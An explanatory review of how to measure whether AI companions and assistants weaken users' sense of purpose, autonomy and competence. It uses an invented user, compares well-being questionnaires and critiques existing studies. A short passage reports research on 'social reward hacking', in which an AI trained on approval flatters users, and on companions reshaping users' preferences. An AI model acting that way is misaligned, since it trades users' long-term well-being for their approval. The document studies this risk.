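# Measuring whether AI companions and assistants erode users' sense of purpose

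## Pleasure, satisfaction and purpose: what has to be told apart

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent that people use mainly to get tasks done. An AI companion is a chatbot that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than a billion people using standalone AI systems each month. Whether this use does them good depends partly on what "good" means. Psychologists have long distinguished between how pleasant a life feels, how satisfied a person is with it, and whether the person lives with purpose, growth and self-direction. These often rise and fall together, but they don't have to. The worry about AI products is that people might keep liking the product and reporting that life is fine while their sense of purpose, competence or self-direction weakens. We can call this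 pattern divergence.

Ruth, an invented user, illustrates the distinctions. She writes monthly repairs reports for a housing association. Two years ago each report took her a week, much of it spent ringing caretakers and arguing over which boilers to replace first. Now an AI assistant drafts the report from the repairs database in a few minutes, and she corrects the occasional figure. In the evenings she talks to an AI companion about her day, usually for about an hour. She sleeps well and has no complaints. But when a friend asks what the reports are for, she no longer has an answer, and she cannot name anything she is working towards.

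### Four readings of one user

Product satisfaction is how much a user likes a product or a reply. Companies infer it from ratings, thumbs-up clicks and continued use, and Ruth's would be high by all of these measures. But it can rise for reasons that have little to do with how her life is going. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes one such reason, "social reward hacking", in which a system whose training rewards approval or long conversations may come to flatter its users, to the detriment of their long-term well-being.

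The next three readings concern Ruth herself. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose advice many national statistical offices follow, treats them as separate components of subjective well-being. Hedonic well-being is the balance of good and bad feelings. The OECD's *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025) calls these feelings affect and ties them to a particular point in time. Ruth felt calm yesterday and worried about very little, so she scores well. Evaluative well-being, or life satisfaction, is a person's considered judgement of life as a whole. Researchers usually group it with the hedonic measures, although someone can look back on a gruelling year and judge it satisfactory. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* describes it as how much you like the life you live. Ruth might rate hers eight out of ten because her job is secure and her evenings are pleasant,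 and she could give that rating without considering what her effort is for.

Eudaimonic well-being is living and functioning well: purpose, growth, competence, self-direction and good relationships. The OECD describes it as covering whether people see what they do as worthwhile and meaningful, and whether they feel competent and autonomous. This is the only component on which Ruth's answers would have dropped. Researchers dispute how cleanly a questionnaire can separate it from the other two, but Ruth's case is at least coherent. A study that measured only her mood, her life satisfaction and her liking for the product would count her as a success.

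### From Aristotle to the modern theories

The word "eudaimonia" comes from Aristotle, who defined it as "activity of the soul in accordance with virtue". On his account, the highest human good is something a person does, and an observer could judge whether someone had achieved it. In the OECD working paper *Measuring Eudaimonic Components of Subjective Well-Being*, Abdallah and Mahoney (2024) point out that the concept can answer both what makes a life ethically good and what makes it good for the person living it. Aristotle treated these questions as almost the same. Most modern researchers take up only the second, which is also the one that matters for Ruth.

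The American psychologist Carol Ryff developed a way to measure the idea in 1989. Well-being research in that decade dealt mostly with happiness, life satisfaction and positive feeling. In *Psychological Well-Being Revisited*, Ryff (2013) recounts that she turned instead to humanistic, existential, developmental and clinical psychology, looked for where those traditions agreed on what it means to function well, and arrived at six dimensions. For each, she described a high scorer and a low scorer. The table condenses these descriptions and adds a guess at where Ruth would fall.

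| Dimension | High scorer | Low scorer | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose in life | Has aims and a sense of direction | Has few goals and sees little meaning | Low |
| Personal growth | Feels that she is still developing | Feels stagnant or bored | Probably low: she has learnt nothing new about the buildings this year |
| Environmental mastery | Manages daily affairs and makes use of opportunities | Feels unable to change her surroundings | Unclear: the reports go out on time, but she no longer influences the repairs |
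| Autonomy | Judges by her own standards and resists social pressure | Relies on others' judgement for important decisions | Falling, if she adopts the assistant's priorities unread |
| Positive relations with others | Has warm, trusting ties and understands give and take | Has few close ties and is unwilling to compromise | Depends on whether the companion has displaced friends |
| Self-acceptance | Feels positive about herself and her past | Feels disappointed with herself | High |

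Ruth's profile is uneven, and averaging the six rows would hide most of what has happened to her. Abdallah and Mahoney note that Ryff regards purpose and growth as the most eudaimonic of the six. They also report a long-standing criticism that Ryff's model has no underlying principle to explain why it includes these six and nothing else.

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed to explain motivation, answers that complaint better. They hold that all people have three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the need to feel that one's activities are self-chosen and that one stands behind them, which is different from being free to do as one likes. Competence is the need to feel able to make progress towards goals one values, and relatedness is the need for closeness and belonging. In recent versions of the theory, something counts as a need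 only if meeting it brings lasting benefits in health, growth and adaptation. Abdallah and Mahoney observe that it remains unsettled whether living well consists in meeting these needs or is merely caused by it. The answer affects whether a drop in Ruth's sense of competence means that she is already living less well or only warns that she may later.

Self-determination theorists leave meaning out of the three needs because they treat it as something that follows when the needs are met. Other psychologists study meaning directly and divide it into three parts. In *The role of significance relative to the other dimensions of meaning*, Martela and Steger (2023) define coherence as the sense that one's life is comprehensible, purpose as the sense of having core goals and a direction, and significance as the sense that one's life has inherent value and is worth living. They showed 241 people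 short descriptions of fictional lives, each strong in one of these parts, and found that readers could tell the three apart. Ruth's life is coherent because she can explain how she came to her job and why her days run as they do. She may also find her life well worth living. But she has lost her sense of purpose, and a single question about whether her life "has meaning" could easily miss that loss.

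Other researchers replace significance with mattering. Martela and Steger define significance as the value of a life to the person living it, and mattering as its value to the world. Ruth could be sure that her life is valuable to her and still wonder whether anyone would notice if the reports stopped.

Abdallah and Mahoney distinguish eudaimonia, meaning ways of thinking and behaving that tend to serve the long-term well-being of oneself and others, from eudaimonic feelings, the desirable experiences that go with living that way. Any questionnaire built on these theories measures only the feelings, which are ordinarily a reasonable proxy for eudaimonia. They may be a weaker proxy with AI, because a user who gets polished work and warm encouragement from a machine could feel more competent without having become so. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) raises a similar concern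 about people who seek emotional support from chatbots, whose sense of competence may grow out of the conversation itself, with no professional or contextual expertise behind it. In that case, a steady competence score would be poor evidence that the user had lost nothing.

### How AI use might weaken purpose, or strengthen it

Several authors have proposed ways that AI use could lower or raise eudaimonic well-being, but all of these are hypotheses. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) traces paths from the design of companions to reduced autonomy and poorer human relationships, and calls its own causal map speculative.

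The simplest route is lost practice, since people become good at things by doing them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cognitive offloading" for handing mental work to an outside system, which can leave a person less engaged with the underlying reasoning. Kirk and colleagues suggest that instant help may satisfy the need for competence only shallowly, because competence includes being able to change one's own behaviour and surroundings. Ruth gets a decent report every month but isn't getting better at knowing which boilers will fail.

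Besides losing skills, users may stop making their own decisions. Bengio and colleagues divide autonomy into authenticity (having values and motives that are really one's own) and agency (being able to act on them). Either could weaken without anyone forcing the user. If the assistant's draft ranks the buildings and Ruth accepts the ranking, she hasn't made the decision, though the report carries her name. The companion might also change what she wants. Kirk and colleagues worry about a relationship that keeps reshaping the preferences it is supposed to serve, and point out that people take advice more readily from those they feel close to.

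A third possibility is that other people come to need the user less. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) reviews the argument that human relationships involve mutual self-disclosure, negotiation and sacrifice, all of which companionship with an AI lacks. Ruth's companion will never need a lift to the hospital, as a friend might, and the caretakers who used to ring her at work can query the database instead. If part of a person's sense of mattering comes from being relied on, it could fade both in private life and at work. However, Knox and colleagues describe users who feel obliged to look after a companion's apparent needs and guilty at the thought of deleting it. Such users might report feeling needed, so anyone with a high score for mattering would also have to be asked who they feel needed by.

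Ruth may also spend time with the companion that she would otherwise have spent with a friend. Kirk and colleagues suggest that, over a longer period, a relationship without friction could leave people less able to handle compromise and conflict with other humans. They also expect loneliness to draw people towards AI, which could create a cycle and would make cause and effect hard to separate in a one-off survey.

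The same changes could also strengthen Ruth's sense of purpose. Offloading reduces practice, but it also frees attention, and she now has several spare days a month. She could spend them visiting the buildings or writing the five-year insulation plan that nobody at the association has ever had time for. The assistant could do the calculations that used to put such a project out of her reach. Kirk and colleagues think that a well-designed system could help people become more of who they want to be, sometimes by holding back help so that a skill survives. A companion might also help Ruth with the question she cannot answer. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* describes people using chatbots to help them reflect on meaning, ethical dilemmas and belief, especially at moments of existential uncertainty, though it adds that the system also constrains the conditions under which they reflect.

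These hypotheses predict different effects. Having less practice should lower competence and growth, and making fewer decisions should lower autonomy. Being needed less should lower mattering, and spending less time with people should lower relatedness. A total score could hide these effects, because a gain on one measure could cancel a loss on another. The effects probably depend largely on what people do with the time they save, so a study that records only hours of AI use would treat Ruth the same whether or not she writes the insulation plan.

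### The objection from paternalism

Ruth has not complained. She is an adult who knows her own life better than any researcher does, and she says it is going well. What authority does anyone have to tell her that contentment is not enough? Laukkonen and colleagues, who want AI systems to support human flourishing, take seriously the danger that such a system can contain hidden values, push users towards a narrow set of goals and present this as benevolence. The history of eudaimonia also gives the objection some weight. *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* notes that philosophers usually class theories like Aristotle's as "objective list" theories, which hold that well-being consists in actually possessing goods such as virtue and friendship.

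But a survey of purpose does not have to rest on a theory of that kind, because respondents decide for themselves what counts as purpose. Ruth's score falls because she reports that her effort no longer seems to be for anything. A sense of direction need not serve a greater good; *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* gives getting rich as an example. Autonomy looks like the harder case, since some scholars regard it as a Western preoccupation. Abdallah and Mahoney answer that what matters is whether people endorse how they live, which they can do while making decisions collectively. They cite findings that autonomy in this sense predicts well-being as strongly in East Asia as in North America.

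The reply holds only if the questionnaire's wording measures endorsement rather than independence. Ryff describes a person high in autonomy as someone who resists social pressure and regulates her behaviour from within. Someone who gladly defers to her family or congregation would fit that description badly but could fit Deci and Ryan's very well, because theirs depends on whether she endorses what she does. The critic therefore has a point about Ryff's wording, and the question about endorsement is safer for a product with users in many cultures.

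Nor is it neutral to leave purpose out. A company that tracks only satisfaction has also taken a view of the good life, namely that contentment is what counts, and many users do not share it. Abdallah and Mahoney cite an American experiment on which outcomes people value most. Being a good moral person and living by one's own values came fourth, behind the health and happiness of oneself and one's family and ahead of 108 other aspects of life. (One of those 108 was autonomy, which is a reason not to assume that every eudaimonic dimension deserves equal weight.)

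Users' immediate desires can also conflict with their desires about those desires. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. Ratings and clicks mostly measure immediate desires. Asking Ruth about her aims takes her other desires into account and leaves her to decide what to do about them. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish guidance that users have authorised in the service of their own higher-order goals from goals that somebody else sets for them.

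A low score therefore does not prove harm. Some people give up ambition after reflection, and are right to. If Ruth looked at her answers from two years ago and said she was glad to have stopped striving, a researcher would have little ground for calling the change a loss. Researchers can add one item to the questionnaire asking whether she welcomes the change.

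## Choosing a questionnaire

To detect divergence, a questionnaire needs some questions on which Ruth would still score well and others on which her score would have dropped. It also has to be short enough that people will answer it again in six months. Researchers rarely need to write one from scratch, because psychologists have already tested many scales of meaning, purpose and need satisfaction. The table compares six likely candidates.

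Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. Most researchers estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which rises when a scale has more items and when those items correlate more strongly with one another.

| Instrument | Sample wording | Items and scoring | Reliability | Time frame | Response to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning in Life Questionnaire (Steger and colleagues, 2006) | "My life has a clear sense of purpose" | 10 items, 1 to 7; separate averages for presence of meaning and search for meaning | .86 to .89 for presence | None | Scores shift between rounds; the cause is often unclear |
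| Ryff's purpose and autonomy scales | "Some people wander aimlessly through life, but I am not one of them" | 3 items per scale in the short form, 7 or 14 in longer ones | About .4 for the three autonomy items | None | Therapy designed to raise the scores has done so |
| Multidimensional Existential Meaning Scale (George and Park) | "I have aims in my life that are worth striving for" | 15 items, 1 to 7; five each on comprehension, purpose and mattering | Above .8 for each part | None | Little evidence |
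| Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale | "I feel capable at what I do" | 24 items, 1 to 5; four on satisfaction and four on frustration for each need | .92 to .94 overall | Adjustable, for example the last two weeks | Researchers use it before and after interventions |
| Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving | "I feel a sense of belonging in my community" | 54 items in 18 short scales | .89 for six adapted items | None | Little evidence |
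| "Worthwhile" item in UK official statistics | Whether "the things you do in your life are worthwhile" | 1 item, 0 to 10 | Alpha needs more than one item | None | The national average fell in the first year of the pandemic |

### What each instrument would pick up

The Meaning in Life Questionnaire is the usual choice, and its presence scale is reliable in different groups. Alpha was .86 among the nurses in *Exploring the Role of Meaning in Life in Relation to Burn-Out Symptoms* and .89 among the young adults who answered a Polish version in *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*. The questionnaire has no separate score for purpose, but three of the five presence items mention it, so a loss of purpose like Ruth's should lower the presence score.

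George and Park's scale measures purpose, comprehension and mattering as separate parts of meaning. Ruth's purpose score would fall while her comprehension score stayed the same. The mattering part would help less, because several of its items are about whether one's life matters in the scheme of the universe, while Ruth doubts whether anyone would notice if the reports stopped. Costin and Vignoles have published a similar three-part scale, with extra items on meaning as a whole.

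Ryff's short form looks attractive because it covers all six of her dimensions in 18 items, but three items are too few to measure any one of them well. *Physical activity and sedentary behavior profiles among prisoners in an open prison* prints enough detail to show this. The standard deviations of the three autonomy items were 1.82, 1.81 and 1.69, and that of their average was 1.21. Squaring the first three and adding them gives 9.44. The sum of the three answers has a standard deviation of 3 × 1.21 = 3.63 and so a variance of 13.18. Alpha is then

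3/2 × (1 − 9.44/13.18) ≈ .42.

More than half the variation in such a score is noise. The study reported a respectable reliability of .725 for all 18 items together, but a total score would hide Ruth's uneven profile. A longer version of Ryff's purpose scale would be a better choice.

The need-satisfaction scale is the safer choice for measuring autonomy. One of Ryff's items begins "I judge myself by what I think is important", so more independent people score higher. The need-satisfaction scale instead measures whether people endorse their own choices. *Understand the Changes in Motivation at Work* gives one of its items as "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want."

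The same scale measures both whether a need is met and whether something is thwarting it. For competence, *Satisfied and Secured* measures satisfaction with items like "I feel capable at what I do" and frustration with items like "I feel insecure about my abilities". Ruth's frustration scores would probably stay low even as her satisfaction scores fell, because nobody is pressuring her or making her feel like a failure. Researchers often reverse-score the frustration items and average all 24 items, so her low frustration would raise her average and partly hide the drop in satisfaction. Studies of AI users should report satisfaction and frustration separately.

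The Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving is the broadest of the six. Some of its 18 scales measure meaning, accomplishment and control over one's life, and others measure mood, trust and belonging. Researchers can pick items from it, so readers can tell little about what a study measured from the inventory's name alone.

The "worthwhile" item takes a few seconds to answer, and there are years of national figures for comparison. But it is an imprecise measure of sense of purpose. Ruth may think it worthwhile that tenants have working boilers and yet have no aims of her own.

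There is less evidence that these scores respond to change than that they are reliable. In *Web-Based Formal Versus Informal Mindfulness Programs for University Students*, a randomised trial, the need-satisfaction scale had alphas of .92, .93 and .94 at its three rounds. These alphas show that answers to the items remained correlated with one another, which could happen whether or not anyone's score changed. In *Stability and changes in meaning in life profiles*, 302 Chinese university students took the Meaning in Life Questionnaire twice, and their presence scores correlated only .42 between rounds. If the students' true scores had not changed and reliability was near its usual .87, the correlation would have been about .87 too. So something changed, though it could as easily have been the students' mood on the day as their lasting sense of meaning.

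### Scoring Ruth by hand

Suppose Ruth filled in the Meaning in Life Questionnaire two years ago and again now, and her friend's question has led her to look for something to work towards. The scoring key in *The association between perceived stress and career adaptability* assigns items 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9 to presence of meaning and items 2, 3, 7, 8 and 10 to search for meaning. *Meaninglessness makes me unhappy* gives one version of item 9 as "My life lacks a clear purpose". This item is worded in the opposite direction from the others, so on a scale from 1 to 7 the scorer subtracts the answer from 8.

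Two years ago Ruth answered 5, 6, 5 and 5 to the first four presence items and 2 to item 9, which is reverse-scored as 6. Now she answers 4, 2, 4 and 3 to the first four and 6 to item 9, which is scored as 2.

- Presence two years ago: (5 + 6 + 5 + 5 + 6) ÷ 5 = 5.4
- Presence now: (4 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 2) ÷ 5 = 3.0

A scorer who forgot to reverse item 9 would get 4.6 and 3.8, and would miss two-thirds of the fall. A similar mistake is easy to make with Ryff's scales. *The words of our inner worlds* describes a version in which 1 means strong agreement and 7 means strong disagreement, so the scorer has to reverse the positively worded items.

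A drop of 2.4 points on the presence scale is large. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) found a standard deviation of 1.32 and a reliability of .89 for the scale among 46 people recruited in public places. The typical error is therefore 1.32 × √(1 − .89), or about 0.44 points, in one person's score and about 0.62 points in the difference between two scores, so a change of up to roughly 1.2 points in a single person could be noise. The true margin is wider because this kind of reliability doesn't account for good and bad days.

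On the search items, Ruth answered 3, 2, 3, 4 and 3 two years ago, an average of 3.0. Now she answers 6, 5, 5, 6 and 5, an average of 5.4. If a researcher averaged all ten items, she would score 4.2 both times. Her loss of purpose and her search for a new one would cancel out, and the researcher would report no change.

The nurses' answers show that the presence and search scales can measure nearly unrelated things. Each scale had an alpha of .86. Doubling a scale's length with items of the same kind should raise that to about .92, by the Spearman–Brown formula. Alpha for all ten items together was instead .73, as one would expect if presence and search items hardly correlated.

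Some researchers have a reason for combining the presence and search scores. *Positive childhood experiences and life satisfaction among Chinese college students* reports a correlation of .72 between them and explains that in interdependent cultures searching for meaning does not imply lacking it, whereas Western samples typically show a negative relation. But the relation is unstable even within one country. Among the 302 Chinese students, the correlation was .24 at the first round and .51 at the second, so a combined score would have had a somewhat different meaning each time. The problem is worse for a product with users in many countries. Reporting the two scales separately avoids it and takes no extra effort.

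### Asking about life or about the AI

A researcher can ask Ruth whether she feels capable in general, or whether the assistant makes her feel capable. She could say that it does, but that she doesn't feel capable in general.

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) gives some idea of how much answers about an AI can differ from answers about life in general. Sahandi and Banks sorted 467 American and British adults who chat with AI for social purposes into five groups, from people who treat it as an object to people who feel closely bonded with it. They adapted the relatedness items to ask how interacting with the AI affected feelings of closeness and care. Average scores ranged from 2.67 in the most detached group to 6.00 in the most bonded, and the grouping accounted for 34% of the variation. It accounted for 4% of the variation when the survey asked how lonely people had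 been in any part of life over the previous two weeks.

Wording is only part of the explanation. Loneliness and closeness are different things, and the researchers had grouped people by their ratings of the AI relationship, so another question about the AI was bound to track those groups more closely. A cleaner comparison would ask the same people the same relatedness questions in both wordings. Still, a company that asked only the AI-specific version could easily mistake a user's warm relationship with its product for good social connection overall.

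Studies of education show how a questionnaire's wording limits what its scores can mean. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compared students' experiences with tutors they believed were human or AI, and changed "in this course" to "in this session" in its competence items. That suits a study of tutoring, but a high score reflects a good session and may not reflect the student's week at all. *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) asked students to answer with both their classes in general and the improvements from an AI tool in mind, so nobody can tell which of the two a student was rating.

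A questionnaire with general wording produced a different result. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Learning Engagement Among Medical Undergraduates*, He, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 498 students at one Chinese medical university an older 21-item scale that asks about needs in life as a whole. Students who used generative AI more reported slightly greater need satisfaction. The correlation was .11, and after adjustment for gender, year and programme the standardised coefficient was .155, or about 2% of the variation. This is some evidence against a large average loss among those students. He and colleagues surveyed them only once, so the result cannot show whether AI use raised or lowered anyone's score. Students who already felt capable may have been more willing to try the tools.

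General items can be ambiguous for people who use AI companions. The 21-item scale, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) prints almost in full, includes "People in my life care about me" and "People I know tell me I am good at what I do." Ruth might or might not count her companion as one of these people. The instructions should define "people" as human beings, and a separate item can cover the AI.

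A questionnaire meant to detect erosion should therefore ask mainly about users' lives, and include questions about AI only to help explain the answers. It makes sense to ask the life questions first, so that thoughts about the product don't affect the answers to them.

### How recent, and how many items

Most of these scales cover life in general. People may answer such questions from a long-held view of themselves, so their scores could take months to reflect a real change. The need-satisfaction scale is easier to adapt to a more recent period. The mindfulness trial used it to cover the last two weeks, and *Understand the Changes in Motivation at Work* used it to cover "this moment of life". Questions about a recent period should detect a change sooner, but they will also pick up the temporary effects of things like a bad cold or an argument with a neighbour.

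For measuring divergence, matching the two sides of the comparison matters most. If the satisfaction question asks about life as a whole and the competence question asks about last week, one score could fall while the other holds steady only because the time frames differ. The wording also has to stay the same from round to round. Researchers following Character.AI users switched their measure of companionship use from a forced choice to a set of ratings in the second round, and acknowledge that this limits comparison between the two rounds.

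The number of items matters more for tracking change than for telling people apart. *Helicopter Parenting and Youth Affective Well-Being* used six items to measure satisfaction of the three needs. Agreement among the autonomy answers was .76 for differences between adolescents, but only .35 for changes within an adolescent over time. Agreement was higher for competence, at .96 and .61.

If .35 is the typical correlation between two autonomy items, a single item would measure change in one person with a reliability of about .35. Two items would reach .52 and four would reach .68. A company surveying a million users can use one noisy item to compare averages, since the errors largely cancel. A study of a few hundred people, or one meant to identify which users' scores are falling, requires at least four items per psychological need.

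Shorter versions of the need scale make that practical. *Parental autonomy support and future education planning* used 12 satisfaction items, four for each need, with an overall alpha of .905. *The relationship between physical exercise and suicidal ideation in college students* used nine, three for each need, with an alpha of .90. With alphas this high, researchers may be tempted to report only the total score. In *Satisfied and Secured*, the three need scores correlated between .73 and .81, so the researchers merged them. But needs that correlate across people in ordinary life may not change together under a new influence.

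### What studies of AI users have measured

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained use to lower well-being. They cite the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving as their measure. The six items they list cover life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and social support. An earlier survey, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, used the same six. None of them measures purpose, autonomy or mastery, although the full inventory has scales for all three. The researchers also combined the six into one score. Their finding concerns mood, satisfaction and connection, and both rounds could have missed a user like Ruth.

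Other large studies have similar gaps. Fong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Generative AI Use and Life Satisfaction*, used a reliable five-item scale, but one item is about whether people have got the important things they want in life. Ruth could agree with that item precisely because her striving is over. Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Frequency*, used a single item for life satisfaction and also measured depressive symptoms. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed regular users of companion chatbots about loneliness. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) measured the same people's dependence, loneliness and connectedness over three rounds.

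A questionnaire's labels can mislead readers about what it measures. In the *Early Signals* questionnaire, "AI use purpose" means what people use AI for. Cao and colleagues' "AI competence" is skill in using AI, which Ruth might have even as her knowledge of boilers fades. Outside AI research, the eudaimonic score in *The Mediation Effect of Eudaimonic Well-Being* combines good feelings, bad feelings (reverse-scored) and satisfaction with personal goals. Such a score would largely track mood, so it could not show a sense of purpose diverging from mood.

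In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Weng, Mi and colleagues (2026) used eudaimonic well-being as their outcome. They asked Chinese adults aged 21 to 40 to imagine taking a long drive (125 people) or buying a laptop (269 people), with the AI doing more or less of the task. In the laptop experiment, average well-being on the adapted scale was 5.56 when the person did nearly everything, 5.82 when the AI advised and the person decided, and 5.06 when the AI took over. The order was the same in the driving experiment, with larger gaps.

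Because Weng and colleagues assigned the versions at random, the scenarios caused the differences, but these were differences in judgements about an imagined event, made within minutes. A decision about one laptop is unlikely to affect anyone's sense of purpose, and people may be poor at predicting how they would feel after two years of accepting an assistant's drafts. The result fits the hypothesis that giving up decisions lowers autonomy, and is a reason to record who makes the final decision as well as hours of use. Weng and colleagues also found the most "AI dependence" under shared control, but they meant useful reliance on a tool, whereas studies of problematic use treat dependence as a harm.

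Banks and Li used the presence scale itself as a background measure. Before talking to an AI companion for 15 minutes, their 46 participants rated how meaningful their lives felt. Those who thought AI capable of planning and judging tended to see more potential for an enriching companionship, but this link appeared only among people with moderate or high meaning in life. The test of whether the link differed between groups was one of eight tests and was not significant (p = .116). Banks and Li did not measure meaning again after the conversation, so their experiment cannot show whether AI companions change it.

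The table puts these outcomes side by side, together with those of a four-week trial of ChatGPT and Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users.

| Study | People | Outcomes | Purpose, autonomy or competence in life as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 a year later | Life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging, support | None |
| ChatGPT trial | ChatGPT users over four weeks | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | None |
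| Claude survey | Claude users | Life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge, relationships | Capability, close to competence |
| *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* | AI users over three rounds | Dependence, problematic use, loneliness, connectedness | None |
| Fong and colleagues | 1,800 Hong Kong adults | Life satisfaction | None |
| Cao and colleagues | 3,283 Chinese students | Life satisfaction, depressive symptoms | None |
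| Liu and colleagues | 404 companion users | Loneliness | None |
| Sahandi and Banks | 467 social users of AI | Loneliness, closeness through the AI | None |
| He and colleagues | 498 medical students | Need satisfaction, engagement with study | Autonomy and competence |
| Weng and colleagues | 125 and 269 adults | Eudaimonic well-being in an imagined scenario | None |

He and colleagues come closest to measuring what Ruth has lost, but they surveyed participants only once and did not ask about purpose. Testing whether purpose and life satisfaction diverge requires at least giving the same AI users a validated purpose scale and a life-satisfaction scale more than once, and none of the ten studies does this.

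### A battery of about four minutes

The following set would fill that gap at little cost. It assumes that people take about eight seconds per item.

| Order | What to ask | Items | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satisfaction with life, on the five-item scale that Fong and colleagues used | 5 | None |
| 2 | Presence of meaning, from the Meaning in Life Questionnaire | 5 | None |
| 3 | Satisfaction of autonomy, competence and relatedness, with "people" defined as human beings | 12 | Past two weeks |
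| 4 | Good feelings and bad feelings | 2 | Past two weeks |
| 5 | Whether the things one does are worthwhile | 1 | None |
| 6 | Whether one welcomes any change in one's aims since the last round | 1 | Since the last round |
| 7 | Satisfaction with the AI product | 1 | Past two weeks |

That makes 27 items, which would take a little under four minutes to answer. Zhang and colleagues' first survey took about ten minutes, so a similar study would have time left for questions about how people use AI.

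The questionnaire uses five items for life satisfaction, although one would be quicker, so that satisfaction and meaning are measured about equally reliably. With one noisy item for satisfaction and five good ones for meaning, a study could detect a fall in meaning, miss an equal fall in satisfaction, and wrongly report that the two had diverged. The "worthwhile" item partly overlaps with the presence scale, but it allows comparison with the general population.

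If researchers can add only one thing, it should be the five search items, scored separately. These take another forty seconds and would distinguish users who have lost a sense of purpose and are looking for a new one from users who are not looking.

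## Showing that purpose fell while satisfaction held: the statistics

A study can show that purpose fell while satisfaction held only if the two are distinct, and some psychologists suspect they are nearly the same. Todd Kashdan, Robert Biswas-Diener and Laura King questioned the value of the distinction in 2008, and large surveys have since strengthened their case. *Measuring well-being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2016 survey of 7,617 people by Disabato and others, in which hedonic and eudaimonic well-being correlated above .90 in all seven world regions.

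Goodman and colleagues, a team that includes Kashdan, then ran their own test on 517 American adults. One set of scales covered life satisfaction, happiness and bad feelings. The other covered the five parts of Martin Seligman's "PERMA" model: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The latent correlation between the two sets, which is the correlation they would have without random error in the scales, was .98. Some overlap was built in because positive emotions are part of both PERMA and hedonic well-being, but the correlation was still .95 when the researchers left out happiness and positive emotions. They also sorted people by their pattern of scores and found three groups, which were low, medium and high on everything. No group had Ruth's pattern, but the smallest group had 103 members, so the researchers could easily have missed a pattern shared by one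 person in thirty.

Other methods give much lower correlations. Goodman and colleagues cite work by Mohsen Joshanloo in which the latent correlations among hedonic, psychological and social well-being ran from .36 to .60. The usual method assigns each scale to only one factor and counts any overlap with another factor as correlation between the two, which can inflate the result. Joshanloo let every scale belong partly to each factor. When Goodman and colleagues did the same, the correlation between their two factors fell to about .85. Meaning, accomplishment and engagement now grouped together, and relationships grouped with mood and satisfaction.

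The single scales are more useful than these broad factors for detecting divergence. In the same data, meaning and life satisfaction correlated at .69, or about .75 after correction for random error, so they shared a little over half of their true variation. *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* reports corrected correlations of .72 between eudaimonia and life satisfaction and .62 between eudaimonia and mood. Its eudaimonia scale has items on things like having realised one's potential. Ryff's 18 items correlated more strongly with life satisfaction, at .85, probably because some of them are about mood, such as "The demands of everyday life often get me down". Goodman and colleagues accept that meaning and positive feeling are distinct facets, and object only to bundling facets into rival "types" of well-being. A study of AI users should therefore compare one facet, such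 as presence of meaning, with life satisfaction, rather than use broad totals.

A high correlation between two measures across people is also weak evidence that a new influence will change both. Left and right arm strength are very highly correlated, but six weeks with one arm in a cast will weaken only that arm.

### Can the two scores move separately?

A sceptic could reasonably object that people may answer every question about their lives from one general feeling, so their answers to the purpose items would follow their mood even if their sense of purpose had not changed. *Wellness as healthy functioning or wellness as happiness*, a response to the 2008 debate, defends eudaimonic thinking partly because it generates hypotheses about which goals and ways of living lead to wellness. That defence needs evidence that purpose and satisfaction scores have different causes, or at least different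 predictors.

Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013), in *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, surveyed 397 American adults to find factors that relate differently to happiness and meaning. Happiness and meaning correlated .63 in one round and .70 in another. The researchers then calculated partial correlations, which relate a factor to happiness with meaning held constant, and to meaning with happiness held constant. Stress went with less happiness (−.47) and more meaning (+.18), as did being "a giver" (−.17 and +.32). The researchers call these results tentative because they tested so many items.

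The result for stress is easy to misread because it holds happiness constant. It compares stressed people with unstressed people who are equally happy, and such pairs are unusual. Without that control, the correlation between stress and meaning, calculated from the published figures, is about −.2, so the stressed people in this sample reported somewhat less meaning. The same calculation for giving yields a correlation of about .28 with meaning and below .1 with happiness. These correlations are what one would expect if being needed supports meaning but does little for mood, and they make Ruth's case more plausible.

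Experiments are better evidence, but their results are mixed. In *Exposure to authoritarian values leads to lower positive affect, higher negative affect*, Womick, Eckelkamp and colleagues (2021) had 1,904 Americans read speeches or short statements and then rate their mood and the meaning in their lives. Authoritarian passages worsened mood but raised ratings of meaning. They also cite a 2013 experiment in which orderly stimuli raised ratings of meaning without changing mood. However, in *The effects of exposure to objective coherence on perceived meaning in life*, Ratner, Burrow and Thoemmes (2016) repeated that experiment with the original materials and greater statistical power, and every test failed to replicate.

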